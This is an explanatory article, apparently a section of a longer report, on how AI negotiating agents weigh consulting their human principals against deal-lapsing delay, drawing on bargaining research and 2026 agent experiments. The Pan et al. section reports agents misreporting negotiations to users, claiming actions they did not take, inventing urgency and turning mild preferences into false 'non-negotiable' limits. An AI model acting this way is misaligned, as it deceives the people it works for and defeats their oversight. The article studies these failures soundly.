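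Negotiators call the second kind of deal integrative, because it uses the differences in what the two sides want. Negotiators will miss such a deal if they assume that whatever helps one side must hurt the other equally. *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation* (De Dreu, 2003) found that people under high time pressure were less likely to drop this assumption when it was wrong, and reached less integrative agreements as a result. They also relied more on stereotypes about their opponents.

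In the machine example, the hurried pair would still reach a deal but would lose a third of the possible gain from these two terms. A principal could recover that value by spotting the trade her agent missed. But she would need to know what each term was worth to both sides, and a request to approve a price doesn't include that. The experiment doesn't show that a second person would find the better deal, because the negotiators with more time found it themselves.

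### Deals struck at the last moment

Even when people have plenty of time to bargain, they often don't agree until just before the deadline. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988), in *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining*, examined experiments with a fixed time limit and found that a large share of agreements came just before it expired. This pattern was more consistent across experiments than the terms of the agreements were. Similarly, in a sample of lawsuits that Williams described in 1983, 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13% on the day of the trial.

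Waiting until the final minute to concede can be a sensible tactic for a buyer, because it leaves the seller no time to make another demand. If both sides reason this way, the best offers arrive when an agent has the least time to refer them to a human.

Suppose talks end at 17:00 and a principal takes 30 minutes to reply on average, with reply times following the exponential pattern from the first section. She has a 98% chance of answering in time if the final offer comes at 15:00, but only a 15% chance if it comes at 16:55. If half of final offers come at each of these times, the survival probability S is 0.57. If she stays by her phone for the last few minutes and answers the late offers in two minutes on average, S rises to 0.95, even if she is no faster earlier in the afternoon.

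Her agent could also tell the other side early that she will be unreachable after 16:00. Negotiators often keep such limits secret for fear of looking weak. In experiments published in 2004, Moore found that revealing a final deadline helped the negotiators who had one because their opponents conceded sooner, even though they had expected it to hurt them. This applies best when the deadline ends the talks. If she will be back at nine the next morning, the other side may wait.

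### When tied hands help

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that negotiators can gain by giving up some of their freedom. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. If he just claims that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. But the buyer could make a binding, recorded bet with a third party and forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who would accept $16,000 must now take it or lose the sale.

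An agent can achieve the same thing without a bet if its instructions are hard to change and the other side can see this. One of Schelling's examples is a government that negotiates within limits set by law. If the legislature clearly won't meet in time to change the law, other countries have to take those limits seriously.

The limit is credible because the principal can't act in time, so quick referral undermines it. Suppose the seller would accept as little as $15,000, and the buyer's agent can pay $16,000 but can ask the buyer for more. The seller can accept $16,000 now and gain $1,000, or he can insist on $17,500 and gain $2,500 if the buyer approves and the sale is still possible when the answer comes. If the buyer is sure to approve, the seller does better to insist whenever the chance that the sale survives the wait is above 40%. The limit works better if the seller doubts that the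 buyer will approve.

A principal who answers within minutes loses fewer deals to delay, but she gives up some of the bargaining power that a fixed limit could bring. To keep that power, she would have to refuse most requests to exceed the limit, and then she would lose some deals she wanted.

The tactic also fails when both sides use it. The table shows the gains in the house example if a flexible pair would agree on $17,500, and if the seller could bind himself to accept no less than $19,000.

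| | Seller flexible | Seller bound at $19,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer flexible** | Buyer $2,500, seller $2,500 | Buyer $1,000, seller $4,000 |
| **Buyer bound at $16,000** | Buyer $4,000, seller $1,000 | No sale |

If each must choose without knowing what the other has done, the buyer gains by binding himself when the seller is flexible but loses by it when the seller is also bound. Neither can do better by changing his behavior when each binds himself 60% of the time. Both are then bound 36% of the time, and in those cases the sale fails even though the house is worth $5,000 more to the buyer than to the seller. Each side gains $1,600 on average, compared with $2,500 if neither could bind himself.

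Consulting the buyer could save some of these sales. If his limit was only an opening position, his agent could ask him for a new one once it was clear the seller would not move, while an agent that never consulted him would lose the deal.

### Negotiators who must answer to others

The payoffs in the house example are those of a game of chicken, in which each side does best by standing firm while the other yields, but both do worst if neither yields. *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* (Mosterd and Rutte, 2000) used a game with this structure to compare people negotiating for themselves with representatives who had to answer to their group. Time pressure made people negotiating for themselves less competitive and more likely to reach agreement, but it made representatives more competitive and more likely to end in impasse.

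This exception to the meta-analysis matters because an agent, by definition, negotiates for someone else. A possible explanation is that a representative with little time is more afraid of having to defend a weak deal than of returning without one. A firm that relies on deadlines to make its agents compromise could get more impasses instead.

The idea that accountability makes negotiators tougher goes back decades. In an early laboratory experiment, *Accountability and Negotiation Behavior*, Klimoski and Ash (1974) found that representatives accountable to their groups had more difficulty reaching agreement. Steinel and co-authors (2009) found that representatives used more competitive tactics when their constituents wanted them to take a hard line.

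Ben-Yoav and Pruitt (1984) showed that accountability can also help. *Accountability to Constituents: A Two-Edged Sword* varied negotiators' accountability and whether they expected to cooperate with the other side in the future. Accountability raised joint gains when they expected to cooperate, but led to more hostile bargaining and lower joint gains when they didn't. Negotiators who need a good result for their own side but must avoid antagonising the other have a strong reason to look for integrative deals, like the exchange of early delivery for immediate payment.

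By that reasoning, accountability should do less harm between a manufacturer and a regular supplier than in the sale of a single used machine. In these experiments, however, the constituents only judge the result, so negotiators never wait for them to approve an open offer. The findings concern how an absent principal affects the negotiator, and any lost deals come from the negotiator's stubbornness.

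A mandate might reduce the stubbornness if it states clearly which deals the principal will accept without complaint. A human buyer who knows that $41,500 is acceptable has less reason to pass up the machine just to look tough. A software agent has no career to protect, though it may still cause an unnecessary impasse by presenting its user's mild preference as a fixed limit.

### "I have to ask my manager"

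Negotiators sometimes claim to need approval when they could agree at once. The claim can make a price look like a fixed limit, as in Schelling's argument, or let the seller reopen a deal that the buyer thought was settled. Suppose a buyer and a salesperson agree on $41,500 for a milling machine. The salesperson goes to see the manager, then returns and says the lowest possible price is $42,300. The salesperson now knows that the buyer will pay $41,500 and has promised her nothing.

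Having said yes once may also make the buyer more likely to pay the higher price. *Low-Ball Procedure for Producing Compliance* (Cialdini et al., 1978) studied a tactic seen among car dealers, who offer a very good price to get a customer's agreement and then take it away. In one experiment, some students agreed to take part in a study before learning that it started at seven in the morning. More of them agreed to come than in a group that knew the time from the start. A salesperson can easily do the same by falsely claiming that the manager has refused the price.

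Fisher and Ury (1981), in *Getting to Yes*, advise negotiators to ask how much authority the other side has before making concessions. If the answer is vague, negotiators can reserve the right to reconsider anything themselves. When the other side announces late in the talks that someone else must approve the deal, Fisher and Ury suggest treating the deal as a draft that binds neither side. The buyer of the milling machine could say she will stand by $41,500 if the manager approves it today, but otherwise may change her terms too.

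This reply works whether or not the manager exists. A salesperson who needs approval can get it, and one who is bluffing has to risk losing the agreed price to ask for another $800. The buyer could also ask to talk to the manager, which saves a round of messages if the claim is true. She should still compare the final price with what she could get elsewhere, since the effort she has already put in isn't a reason to pay more.

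An agent that really does need approval will meet the same defences. A dealer who expects the buyer's principal to demand another discount may hold one back to concede later. If he would sell for $41,000, he might offer the agent no less than $41,800. The principal then either needs another round of talks to win back the $800 or accepts a higher price than her agent could have got if it had been able to close the deal. If the agent says at the outset which terms need approval, and that the principal won't reopen the others, the dealer has less reason to hold anything back.

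## Software negotiators that can question their user

An agent that has told a dealer which terms need approval must still decide when it is worth asking its principal a question. Researchers developed rules for this years before language models could negotiate. In their models, a question takes the principal some effort, but the other side's offer stays open while she answers. The latest experiments with language models make the same assumption. None of this work measures the losses from delay, but it does show how much a question can be worth, and a wait is easy to add to the calculation.

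### Which question to ask first

Baarslag and Gerding (2015), in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, consider an agent whose user hasn't told it what every possible deal is worth to her. For each deal, the agent has a range of likely values and an estimate of the chance that the other side would agree. It can ask the user about a deal and learn its exact value to her, but each question carries a penalty that represents the bother to her.

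The value of one question depends on the answers to the others, because a good first answer can make the rest unnecessary. Comparing every sequence of questions soon becomes impractical, since even ten deals can be arranged in 3.6 million orders.

Baarslag and Gerding found the solution in a 1979 paper by the economist Martin Weitzman. In what economists call Pandora's problem, a searcher faces several closed boxes. Each contains an unknown prize and costs something to open, and she may keep only one prize. Weitzman proved that she can rank the boxes by an index that she calculates for each box separately. If a box contains an uncertain prize x and costs c to open, its index is the number z that solves

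c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

where E stands for the average over all possible values of x. A searcher who already has a prize worth exactly z would gain as much from opening the box, on average, as it costs her.

Suppose a machine could be worth anything from $0 to $1,000 to a manufacturer after subtracting its price, with every amount equally likely. Asking the purchasing manager about it takes $20 of her time. If the agent already has a deal worth $800, this machine has a 20% chance of being better, and if it is, the average gain is $100. The expected improvement is therefore $20, which equals the cost of asking, so the index is $800. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cost is 0.02 and z is 0.8.

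A second machine is worth between $640 and $660. Its index is its average value minus the cost of the question, which comes to only $630. The agent should therefore ask about the first machine before the second. The first is worth less on average, but a very good answer about it would make the second question unnecessary.

The agent stops asking when its best known deal is worth more than every remaining index. In this example, it buys the first machine if the manager values it at more than $630. Otherwise, it asks about the second machine and buys that one. The manufacturer gains $678 on average, compared with $671 if the agent asks in the opposite order.

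The other side may also refuse a deal. Baarslag and Gerding allow for this by replacing the deal's value with a weighted average of that value and what the agent expects to get if the talks continue. They tested the rule in 200 invented scenarios, each with ten possible deals and a simulated opponent. It beat four simpler rules over most of the range of question costs. Once a question cost about 65% of the value of a perfect deal, the agent's best choice was to end the talks without asking anything. These results somewhat overstate the rule's performance, because the agents' probability estimates were accurate by design.

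For anyone worried about delay, a more serious drawback of the rule is that the agent can offer or accept only deals the user has already valued. In Baarslag and Gerding's example, an agent is buying software for Alice near the end of a negotiation. Getting no software is worth 0.2 to her, and each question subtracts 0.2 from her payoff. The supplier has offered a risky package, worth anything from 0 to 1, and a safe one, worth 0.4 to 0.6. A third package is worth 0.8 to 0.9, but the supplier has only a 50% chance of agreeing to it.

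Under the rule, the agent asks about the risky package first and, if the answer is disappointing, about the third. Alice then gets 0.35 on average. An agent that could propose the third package without asking would get her 0.525, half of 0.85 plus half of 0.2. Her answer about the third package can't change what the agent does, because even at 0.8 that package would be the best remaining choice. The agent asks only because it must have an answer before acting, just as a semi-automated agent must get approval for every deal.

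### Questions that could change the offer

In *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, Baarslag and Kaisers (2017) describe an agent that can make an offer based on its best guess of what a deal is worth to the user. It can also ask questions that narrow the range of possible values without settling the exact one, such as whether a deal is worth more than a certain amount. A question's value is the average result of the agent's best plan after hearing the answer, minus the result of its best plan without asking. The agent asks only if that value exceeds the cost of asking.

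In one example, a household's agent trades electricity with a neighbour. The agent can offer battery capacity now or some energy fifteen minutes later. The battery deal is worth 0.7 to the household, the later deal is worth somewhere between 0.5 and 1, and the neighbour would accept either with 80% probability. The later deal is worth 0.75 on average, so the agent would offer it first and the battery deal second. This plan earns 0.712 on average.

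The agent could first ask the householder whether the later deal is worth more than 0.75. If she says yes, the plan stays the same. If she says no, the later deal is worth only 0.625 on average, and the agent should offer the battery deal first. Asking raises the agent's average earnings by 0.024, to 0.736. If the battery deal were worth 0.6, neither answer would change the order, so asking would gain nothing.

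If the neighbour may find another supplier while the householder thinks, asking yields 0.736 × S, where S is the probability that the neighbour is still available. That exceeds the 0.712 from not asking only when S is above 0.967, so the agent shouldn't ask even a free question if the wait carries a 4% chance of losing the neighbour.

Baarslag and Kaisers tested their rule in three scenarios from a 2012 negotiating competition, with 258 possible yes-or-no questions. They compared it with agents that chose the questions that would teach them most about the user's preferences. The new rule did better at every question cost, probably because much of what an agent can learn about those preferences concerns deals the other side would never accept. It also did significantly better than asking nothing as long as each question cost less than 6% of the best attainable result.

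The rule considers one question at a time, so it can overlook two questions that are useful only together. The simulated opponents also only accepted or refused offers and never made their own.

### Adding the wait to the index

Weitzman's original formula can take account of waiting, because it discounts prizes that arrive later. Suppose all the offers come from one seller, who may leave while the agent waits for an answer. If the seller leaves, the agent loses the deal it already had as well as the one it asked about. The index then solves

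c = S × E[max(x − z, 0)] − (1 − S) × z

The last term is the expected loss of the available deal. The table applies the formula to the machine worth between $0 and $1,000, where a question still costs $20. It assumes that the seller stays for 8 hours on average and that times are exponentially distributed, as in the first section.

| Average reply time | S | Index z |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | 1 | $800 |
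| 25 minutes | 0.95 | $665 |
| 2 hours | 0.80 | $467 |
| 8 hours | 0.50 | $245 |

An agent that already has a deal worth $500 should ask the manager about this machine if the answer is instant. If the manager takes two hours on average to answer, the agent should take the $500 deal without asking. With that delay, the risk of losing a $467 deal costs $93, almost five times as much as the manager's time.

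The ranking is less reliable when the offers come from different sellers, because they expire at different times. The agent may do better to ask first about an offer that is about to expire, even if another has a higher index. The index rule also assumes that the agent asks one question at a time. When the main drawback of asking is the wait, one message with five questions may be better than five messages, even if some answers turn out to be unnecessary.

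### A competition with penalties for asking

In 2020, the organisers of the Automated Negotiation League, part of an annual competition for negotiating software, asked entrants to build agents that could question their users during a negotiation. *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League* (Ninagawa, Mohammad and Greenwald, 2021) describes the rules and one of the finalists, AgentKT. Each agent started with a partial ranking of possible deals by its user's preferences, including the best and the worst. It could ask the user where another deal belonged in the ranking, but doing so incurred a penalty.

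AgentKT used these questions to find out which issues mattered most. If the user's ideal party had jazz, for example, the agent might ask about the same party with classical music. The further this party fell in the ranking, the more the user cared about the music. After one such question for each issue, AgentKT asked about three deals it was likely to offer.

The organisers let agents question the user while bargaining, so a question did not stop the talks. In the opening rounds, while it was still questioning its user, AgentKT repeatedly offered the user's ideal deal and accepted nothing. A human buyer does much the same when she keeps a dealer talking while she waits for her manager. She could lose the deal if the dealer has another customer.

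| Finalist | Average value of deals | Penalty for questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AhBuNe Agent | 0.662 | 0.007 | 0.655 |
| Hamming agent | 0.648 | 0 | 0.648 |
| Shine agent | 0.659 | 0.019 | 0.640 |
| AgentKT | 0.664 | 0.030 | 0.634 |
| ANGEL party | 0.610 | 0 | 0.610 |

AgentKT got the most valuable deals but finished fourth because it asked a fixed number of questions regardless of how much information it already had. The winner's deals were almost as valuable, and its penalty was less than a quarter of AgentKT's. Two of the five finalists incurred no penalty, and one of them came second. Ninagawa and colleagues conclude that the initial rankings probably contained enough information. The agents also differed in how well they bargained, so the table doesn't show how much the questions helped.

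Ninagawa and colleagues planned to adopt an algorithm that Mohammad and Nakadai published in 2018. It calculates the value of every possible question and stops when none is worth asking, which would have prevented AgentKT's mistake.

### Language models with a user to consult

These older agents needed their users' preferences as numbers or rankings. A language model can work from an ordinary conversation, but it has no built-in formula for when to consult the user. In the October 2026 experiment by Pan and colleagues, the models decided when to do so during negotiations. The researchers compared these models with agents that acted alone on written preferences, much as agents did in the trial market Project Deal.

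The table also includes the two versions with less active users. In both, the user answered every question during the talks with a stock phrase and approved any deal. In one version, the user gave advice before the talks began, while in the other, the passive user only passed on the written preferences.

| User | Payout compared with acting alone | Agent misled its user | Agent misled the other side |
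|---|---|---|---|
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% of runs | 5.5% of runs |
| Active only at the start | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Passive | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| None | – | – | 2.6% |

The passive user made no significant difference to payouts. A company that asks a busy manager to click "approve" on every deal may therefore gain nothing from her involvement, even before counting the deals it loses while she is away.

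The published transcripts show a limit of 40 turns. An agent could consult its user once per turn without using up the turn, but there was a separate limit on the number of messages. When a run ended without agreement, the user received 5 points in the camping game and nothing in the other six games. The averages include these runs, but Pan and colleagues do not report how many there were. Users may therefore have caused some additional impasses, with better terms in the remaining deals more than making up for them.

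The experiment did not measure how long people take to reply, but its results can be used to estimate how many deals could lapse before the gains disappeared. Pan and colleagues express each gain as a share of the highest average payout in the game. On that scale, agents that can question their user would lose their average advantage if about 14% of their deals lapsed, slightly more than the 12% implied by the first section's simpler reading. In the simple price haggle, they would lose it at about 36%, compared with 26% on the simpler reading.

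If offers last 8 hours on average and the agent waits only once, the user can take 76 minutes on average to answer before the delay cancels the advantage of consulting. Agents with a user made 5.0 offers per negotiation, compared with 2.9 for those without. An agent that consulted its user before each of five offers, and again for final approval, would wait six times, so the user would have to answer within about 12 minutes on average.

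### Why advice raised payouts

Agents with a user made more ambitious opening offers on average and, in six of the seven games, conceded in smaller steps. Ambitious opening offers were fairly consistently linked to higher payouts, but the link between small concessions and payouts was weaker.

The gain from having an active user doesn't seem to come from learning the user's preferences. An agent with a passive user knew those preferences and gained nothing. In an additional test, Pan and colleagues gave the preferences directly to agents with an active user, and the gain was the same as when the agents had to ask.

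The active user added bargaining advice. In the camping game, where two campers divide food, water and firewood, one user told its agent to open with a strong but negotiable proposal and to give up water before anything else. This user was GPT-5.6 Terra, as in all the main runs. When Terra was also the agent, and so in effect received advice from another copy of itself, payouts still rose by 9.6%.

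A firm might therefore get part of this benefit by having a second model advise its negotiator, which would take seconds. Pan and colleagues did not compare human advisers with software ones, and real users may give better or worse advice than Terra. When Claude Sonnet 5 replaced Terra as the user for three of the agent models, the average gain fell from 25% to 11% in dividing $100 but rose from 15% to 20% in the bicycle sale.

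The benefit also depends on the agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 19.0% from having a user, but Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7%, which is not clearly different from zero. In a negotiation over an engineer's contract, consulting a user lowered Sonnet 5's payout by 23%.

The 13.7% average partly reflects how the researchers scored the games. In the car sale, the seller's payout is the entire price, so an extra $150 on a $13,000 car raises it by about 1%. In the bicycle sale, the seller's payout is only the amount above $650, and the two sides have just $100 to divide, so an extra $10 is a large improvement. Users raised payouts by 1.4% in the car sale and 12.4% in the bicycle sale, but these figures don't show that advice matters more when selling bicycles.

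Most of the gains also came from the other side. When two agents haggle over a price or divide $100, every extra dollar for one is a dollar less for the other. In the two games where both sides could gain by trading items they valued differently, having a user to consult made no significant difference. If every negotiator had someone to consult, the gains in the price games would largely cancel out, but both sides would still have to wait.

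### Leaving out the final approval

The most useful result for reducing delay is in the paper's appendix. Pan and colleagues repeated some of the games with four of the models, without requiring the user to approve the finished deal. The agent could still ask for advice during the talks.

| Version | Payout compared with acting alone | Agent misled its user |
|---|---|---|
| Active user with final approval | +24.0% | 13.4% of runs |
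| Active user without final approval | +22.5% | 4.3% |
| Active only at the start | +18.6% | 9.7% |

The gains are larger than in the main results because the table covers only some of the games and models. Removing the approval step barely worsened the results, and it avoids a wait that puts a finished deal at risk. If each wait has an S of 0.95, skipping this one saves about one deal in twenty. Agents also misled their users less often, which makes sense because a request for approval is another chance to misreport the terms.

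An opening conversation kept more than three-quarters of the gain in these games, compared with about half in the full experiment. A principal who is hard to reach could therefore benefit from discussing the negotiation thoroughly at the start and letting the agent close within the agreed limits. However, the simulated users had simple, stable preferences, while someone buying a company or a house may not know what she wants until she sees a real offer.

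Final approval did catch some mistakes. In a game about dividing hats, books and a ball, an agent told its user that the other side had offered both hats and the ball, when the other side had kept the ball. The user told the agent to accept, but the researchers' software attached the exact terms to the request for approval, and the user refused. The offer was worth 6 points to the user, not the 7 the agent had promised. The agent then had to resume negotiating, and the user could have lost those 6 points if the other side had been able to leave.

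### False limits and invented urgency

Agents with a user were also more likely to turn the user's preferences into ultimatums. Pan and colleagues call this preference hardening, and it occurred in 17% of runs with a user and 3% of runs without. One user wanted its agent to aim for a certain figure but made clear that it could settle for less. The agent then told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable".

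Human representatives who must answer to a group can also become more stubborn. A false limit might work as a bluff, but taking a harder line had almost no relation to payouts. A false limit can also make a later referral to the user less useful. If the agent has called $40,000 its absolute maximum and returns two hours later with approval for $41,500, the dealer has good reason to ask for $43,000.

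Agents misled their users in some way in 14.3% of runs, with rates ranging from 1.6% for Terra to 50% for Haiku 4.5. Misreporting the talks was the most common problem, and in 3.3% of runs an agent claimed to have done something it hadn't. In one game, a user told its agent to offer $42 and accept the other side's $43 only if that failed. The agent accepted $43 at once, then reported that the other side had "held firm".

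In another run, the agent pressed its user to accept, claiming the seller wouldn't lower the price, although the seller had never said so. The agent from the first section that gave its user two minutes to object said in the same message that 36 moves remained.

Misleading the user did not measurably increase payouts. It was also no less common when the user could read the whole negotiation and so could have checked the agent's reports. All these rates are approximate because another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged the transcripts. One of the researchers labelled 20 runs by hand, and the judge's labels mostly agreed with theirs, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

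False urgency undermines any rule for deciding when to ask or how long to think, because such a rule depends on knowing how long an offer will last. A firm can reduce this risk by having separate software attach the other side's original message, including any deadline, to every referral. The manager would then see whether a two-minute deadline came from the dealer or from her own agent.

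## AI agents that trade without asking

The simulated users in Pan and colleagues' experiment were always available to answer, but AI agents in two other trials had nobody to consult. In one, employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let agents trade their belongings. In the other, Microsoft researchers had agents order from simulated restaurants and building contractors. These trials show which mistakes agents make when they can't ask a human, and how much business a seller might lose by answering late. They don't measure how long consulting a human takes, because no agent ever waited for one.

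### A market among colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in the company's San Francisco office in December 2025. Each of the 69 participants had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Their answers became the agents' instructions. The agents then traded in the office messaging system, where software picked them in random order to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They never went back to their humans for advice or approval.

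The agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met to exchange the goods. In a survey, they rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was close to 4. Most said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But the participants had volunteered, worked for the company that made the agents, and were spending money it had given them, so other people might be less satisfied.

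One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent could have avoided this by asking him before the purchase, or the interviewer could have asked what he already owned before any offer was pending.

Asking both sides to approve every deal would have meant 372 approvals, more than five per person. Project Deal had no group whose agents could consult their users, so it can't show whether these approvals would have been worthwhile. Suppose, for illustration, that buying the snowboard wasted $60 and each of the other 185 purchases left the buyer $8 better off, or $1,480 in total. If requiring approval prevented only the snowboard purchase, buyers would be worse off overall once more than 4% of the good deals lapsed. They would do better if their agents asked only about expensive purchases, or those most likely to duplicate something they own.

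Anthropic notes that it does not think people should deploy agents in the real world to trade without any human sign-off. It also says the agents' messages contained what it calls confabulated details. For example, one agent apologised for a late reply and blamed a house move while arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog.

### What the owners failed to notice

A person who approves deals can catch only the problems she can see. Anthropic ran three more copies of the market, in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, it randomly assigned each participant's agent to run on either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less than Haiku agents did. These differences are large given the median price of $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding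 bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38.

The participants hardly noticed the difference between the two models, and rated their deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. An owner with a veto would have caught the second snowboard at once, but might well have let the bike sell for $38.

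Instructions to bargain hard also made little difference. Sellers who gave them received about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for higher prices in their interviews. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found no significant effect. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the simulated users whose opening advice raised payouts were more specific, for example about which goods to give up first. Such advice may help an agent more than an instruction to be tough. An owner with ten minutes to brief her agent should probably use them to tell it her prices and what she already owns.

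### How the first proposal wins

Delay matters more when several sellers compete for the same order. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which some agents shopped for customers and others represented businesses. For example, if a customer wanted a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating, her agent would search a directory, send questions to some of the restaurants, receive proposals with prices and pay for the one it chose.

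An order counted as a success only if it met every requirement. The researchers valued a successful order at twice the average price of what the customer wanted. If a dish cost $11 on average, an agent that bought it for $10 at a suitable restaurant gained $12 for her. If she had asked for outdoor seating and the restaurant had none, she lost the $10.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a blog post about the study, reports how often five models that completed purchases in the test chose the first, second or third proposal they received.

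| Buyer's model | Chose first proposal | Chose second | Chose third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT OSS 20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that answering first gives a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but the smallest advantage they mention is 4.5-fold. In that case, GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors and chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

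All these percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, so each may be based on as few as fifteen choices. In that case, if Sonnet 4.5 had made one choice differently, the first seller's advantage over the third could have dropped from 14-fold to 6.5-fold. The preference for the first proposal is still clear, though its exact size is uncertain.

The study's test doesn't fully support its claim that speed beats quality. Bansal and colleagues don't describe any difference in quality between the competing proposals. If all three were equally good, an agent lost nothing by taking the first. The test shows that the fastest of several similar sellers usually wins, but not that a fast seller would beat a slower one with a clearly better offer.

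Another test helps explain the preference for the first proposal. Three identical businesses appeared in different orders in the search results, and GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often, so these models didn't simply favour whichever business was listed first. When the first proposal arrived, the agent probably had nothing to compare it with, and it paid instead of waiting.

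An agent that always accepts the first proposal can still make a deal, but the deal may be worth less. Suppose three suitable restaurants would each charge between $9 and $13 for the dish, with every price equally likely. On average, the first proposal costs $11 and the cheapest of the three costs $10, so the agent gains its customer $11 per order instead of $12.

### What a late seller loses

If a restaurant's agent must consult the owner before it sends a proposal, the proposal will usually arrive last, because rival agents answer within seconds. A restaurant competing on equal terms with two others, for customers whose agents choose as Sonnet 4.5 did, would win a third of the sales if proposals arrived in random order. It would win only 6.7% if its own proposal always arrived last, a drop of four-fifths. If its agent consulted the owner about one request in ten, the restaurant would lose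 8% of its sales.

In this example, the customer's request lapses as soon as the customer accepts another restaurant's proposal, though no offer expires. The owner may therefore never learn that she was too late, and her log would show that the customer turned down her proposal.

She could avoid most of the loss by approving a price list in advance, so the agent could send ordinary proposals immediately and consult her only about unusual requests. The agent might also send a provisional price while it waits for her answer. Bansal and colleagues did not test whether a provisional price would keep a buyer's agent from paying someone else.

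The owner would also want to know how large a discount makes up for a late reply. A researcher could find out by cutting the price of later proposals by known amounts until buyers' agents chose them as often as the first. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) similarly measures the effect of marketing messages on AI shoppers by the price premium each message can offset. It also reports a strong bias towards options that come first, so the researcher would have to separate that bias from the effect of delay.

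A marketplace could remove the reward for speed by holding all proposals for a few minutes and then showing them to the buyer's agent together, like the batch auctions economists have proposed for share trading. It could hold proposals for a kitchen renovation for two days, which would give every contractor time to consult someone.

Consultation may even help the buyer. While an agent waits for its user to approve a restaurant, the other two proposals have time to arrive, and the user can compare all three if the agent passes them on. Microsoft recommends that agents assist people with decisions instead of replacing them. The published experiments involved no humans, but Microsoft plans to study markets that do.

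### Newer models and early stopping

The models in the Microsoft study date from 2025 or earlier, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the arrival-order test with newer models. Research from 2026 suggests that strong models can compare options well when they see them together but still stop looking too soon.

Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, asked 28 models to choose between real New York hotels, and swapped the order of the options to see whether the choice changed. Five models, all small (8 billion parameters or fewer), picked the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time regardless of price or quality. The other 23 responded to the hotels themselves, though some only weakly. Since the models saw all the options at once, the test doesn't measure whether they would accept one offer before seeing the next.

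Kireyev also shows why a mandate needs more than a price limit. Faced with identical choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393, because the models weighed price and quality differently. A user who sets only a $400 limit leaves that weighing to the model. She could instead say beforehand how much extra she would pay for a better room, which would not delay the booking.

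In an online shop, the agent has to decide when to stop looking. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built imitation shops in which one product was clearly the best for each user. Agents from five model families bought it 78.6% of the time in neutral shops, but only 17.3% when the shops promoted other products through means such as sponsored slots and discounts. In the largest shop, with 2,112 products on 88 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best product in 90% of its neutral trials and in none of the 50 trials with promotion. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought something that met the user's basic requirements.

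The speed of sellers' replies didn't affect this experiment, but the mistake resembles the one in Microsoft's market, where agents settled for an acceptable option before seeing the alternatives. In a separate test, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. The number of attempts in which agents looked at it rose from 45 to all 60, while the number in which they bought it rose from none to 48.

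Sol also ranked preferences that the user hadn't ranked. When a request mentioned two, such as low weight and long battery life, it usually bought the product that was best on whichever came first in the sentence. The agent could have asked her which mattered more, and that question would be worth a wait if she had to give up one for the other. Here, a later page listed a product that was best on both, so she didn't have to choose.

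A better procedure can fix much of this without a human. Li and colleagues made agents write down the user's objective before browsing and verify their decision before buying, which raised Sol's success rate in the large shop from zero to 80%. These checks take extra time, but the user doesn't have to be available for them. With the same procedure, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, bought the best product only 4.2% of the time.

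Selling agents can hurry too. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), the seller's agent could talk to several buyers before agreeing to a deal. GPT-5.1 without extended reasoning talked to only 1.1 buyers on average. In 69% of cases it still sold to the buyer who valued the goods most, largely because that buyer often made the highest opening offer. With more reasoning, GPT-5.1 talked to 3.8 buyers but sold to the one who valued the goods most only 47% of the time. An agent the researchers trained for this task did best. It talked to 2.4 buyers and waited to agree until the strongest one had raised its offer.

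More contact with buyers alone therefore didn't lead to better choices. Similarly, when Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results for Microsoft's shopping agents from 3 to 100, customers gained less with every model tested, and 65% less with Claude Sonnet 4. Waiting for more offers helps only if the agent, or the person it consults, can pick out the good ones.

### Walmart's supplier chatbot

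Many business negotiations move so slowly that a manager's delay hardly matters. Walmart has used a chatbot made by the software company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers too small to get much attention from its buyers. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 pilot in Canada. Walmart's staff set limits in advance on terms such as discounts and payment dates, and the chatbot bargained within them.

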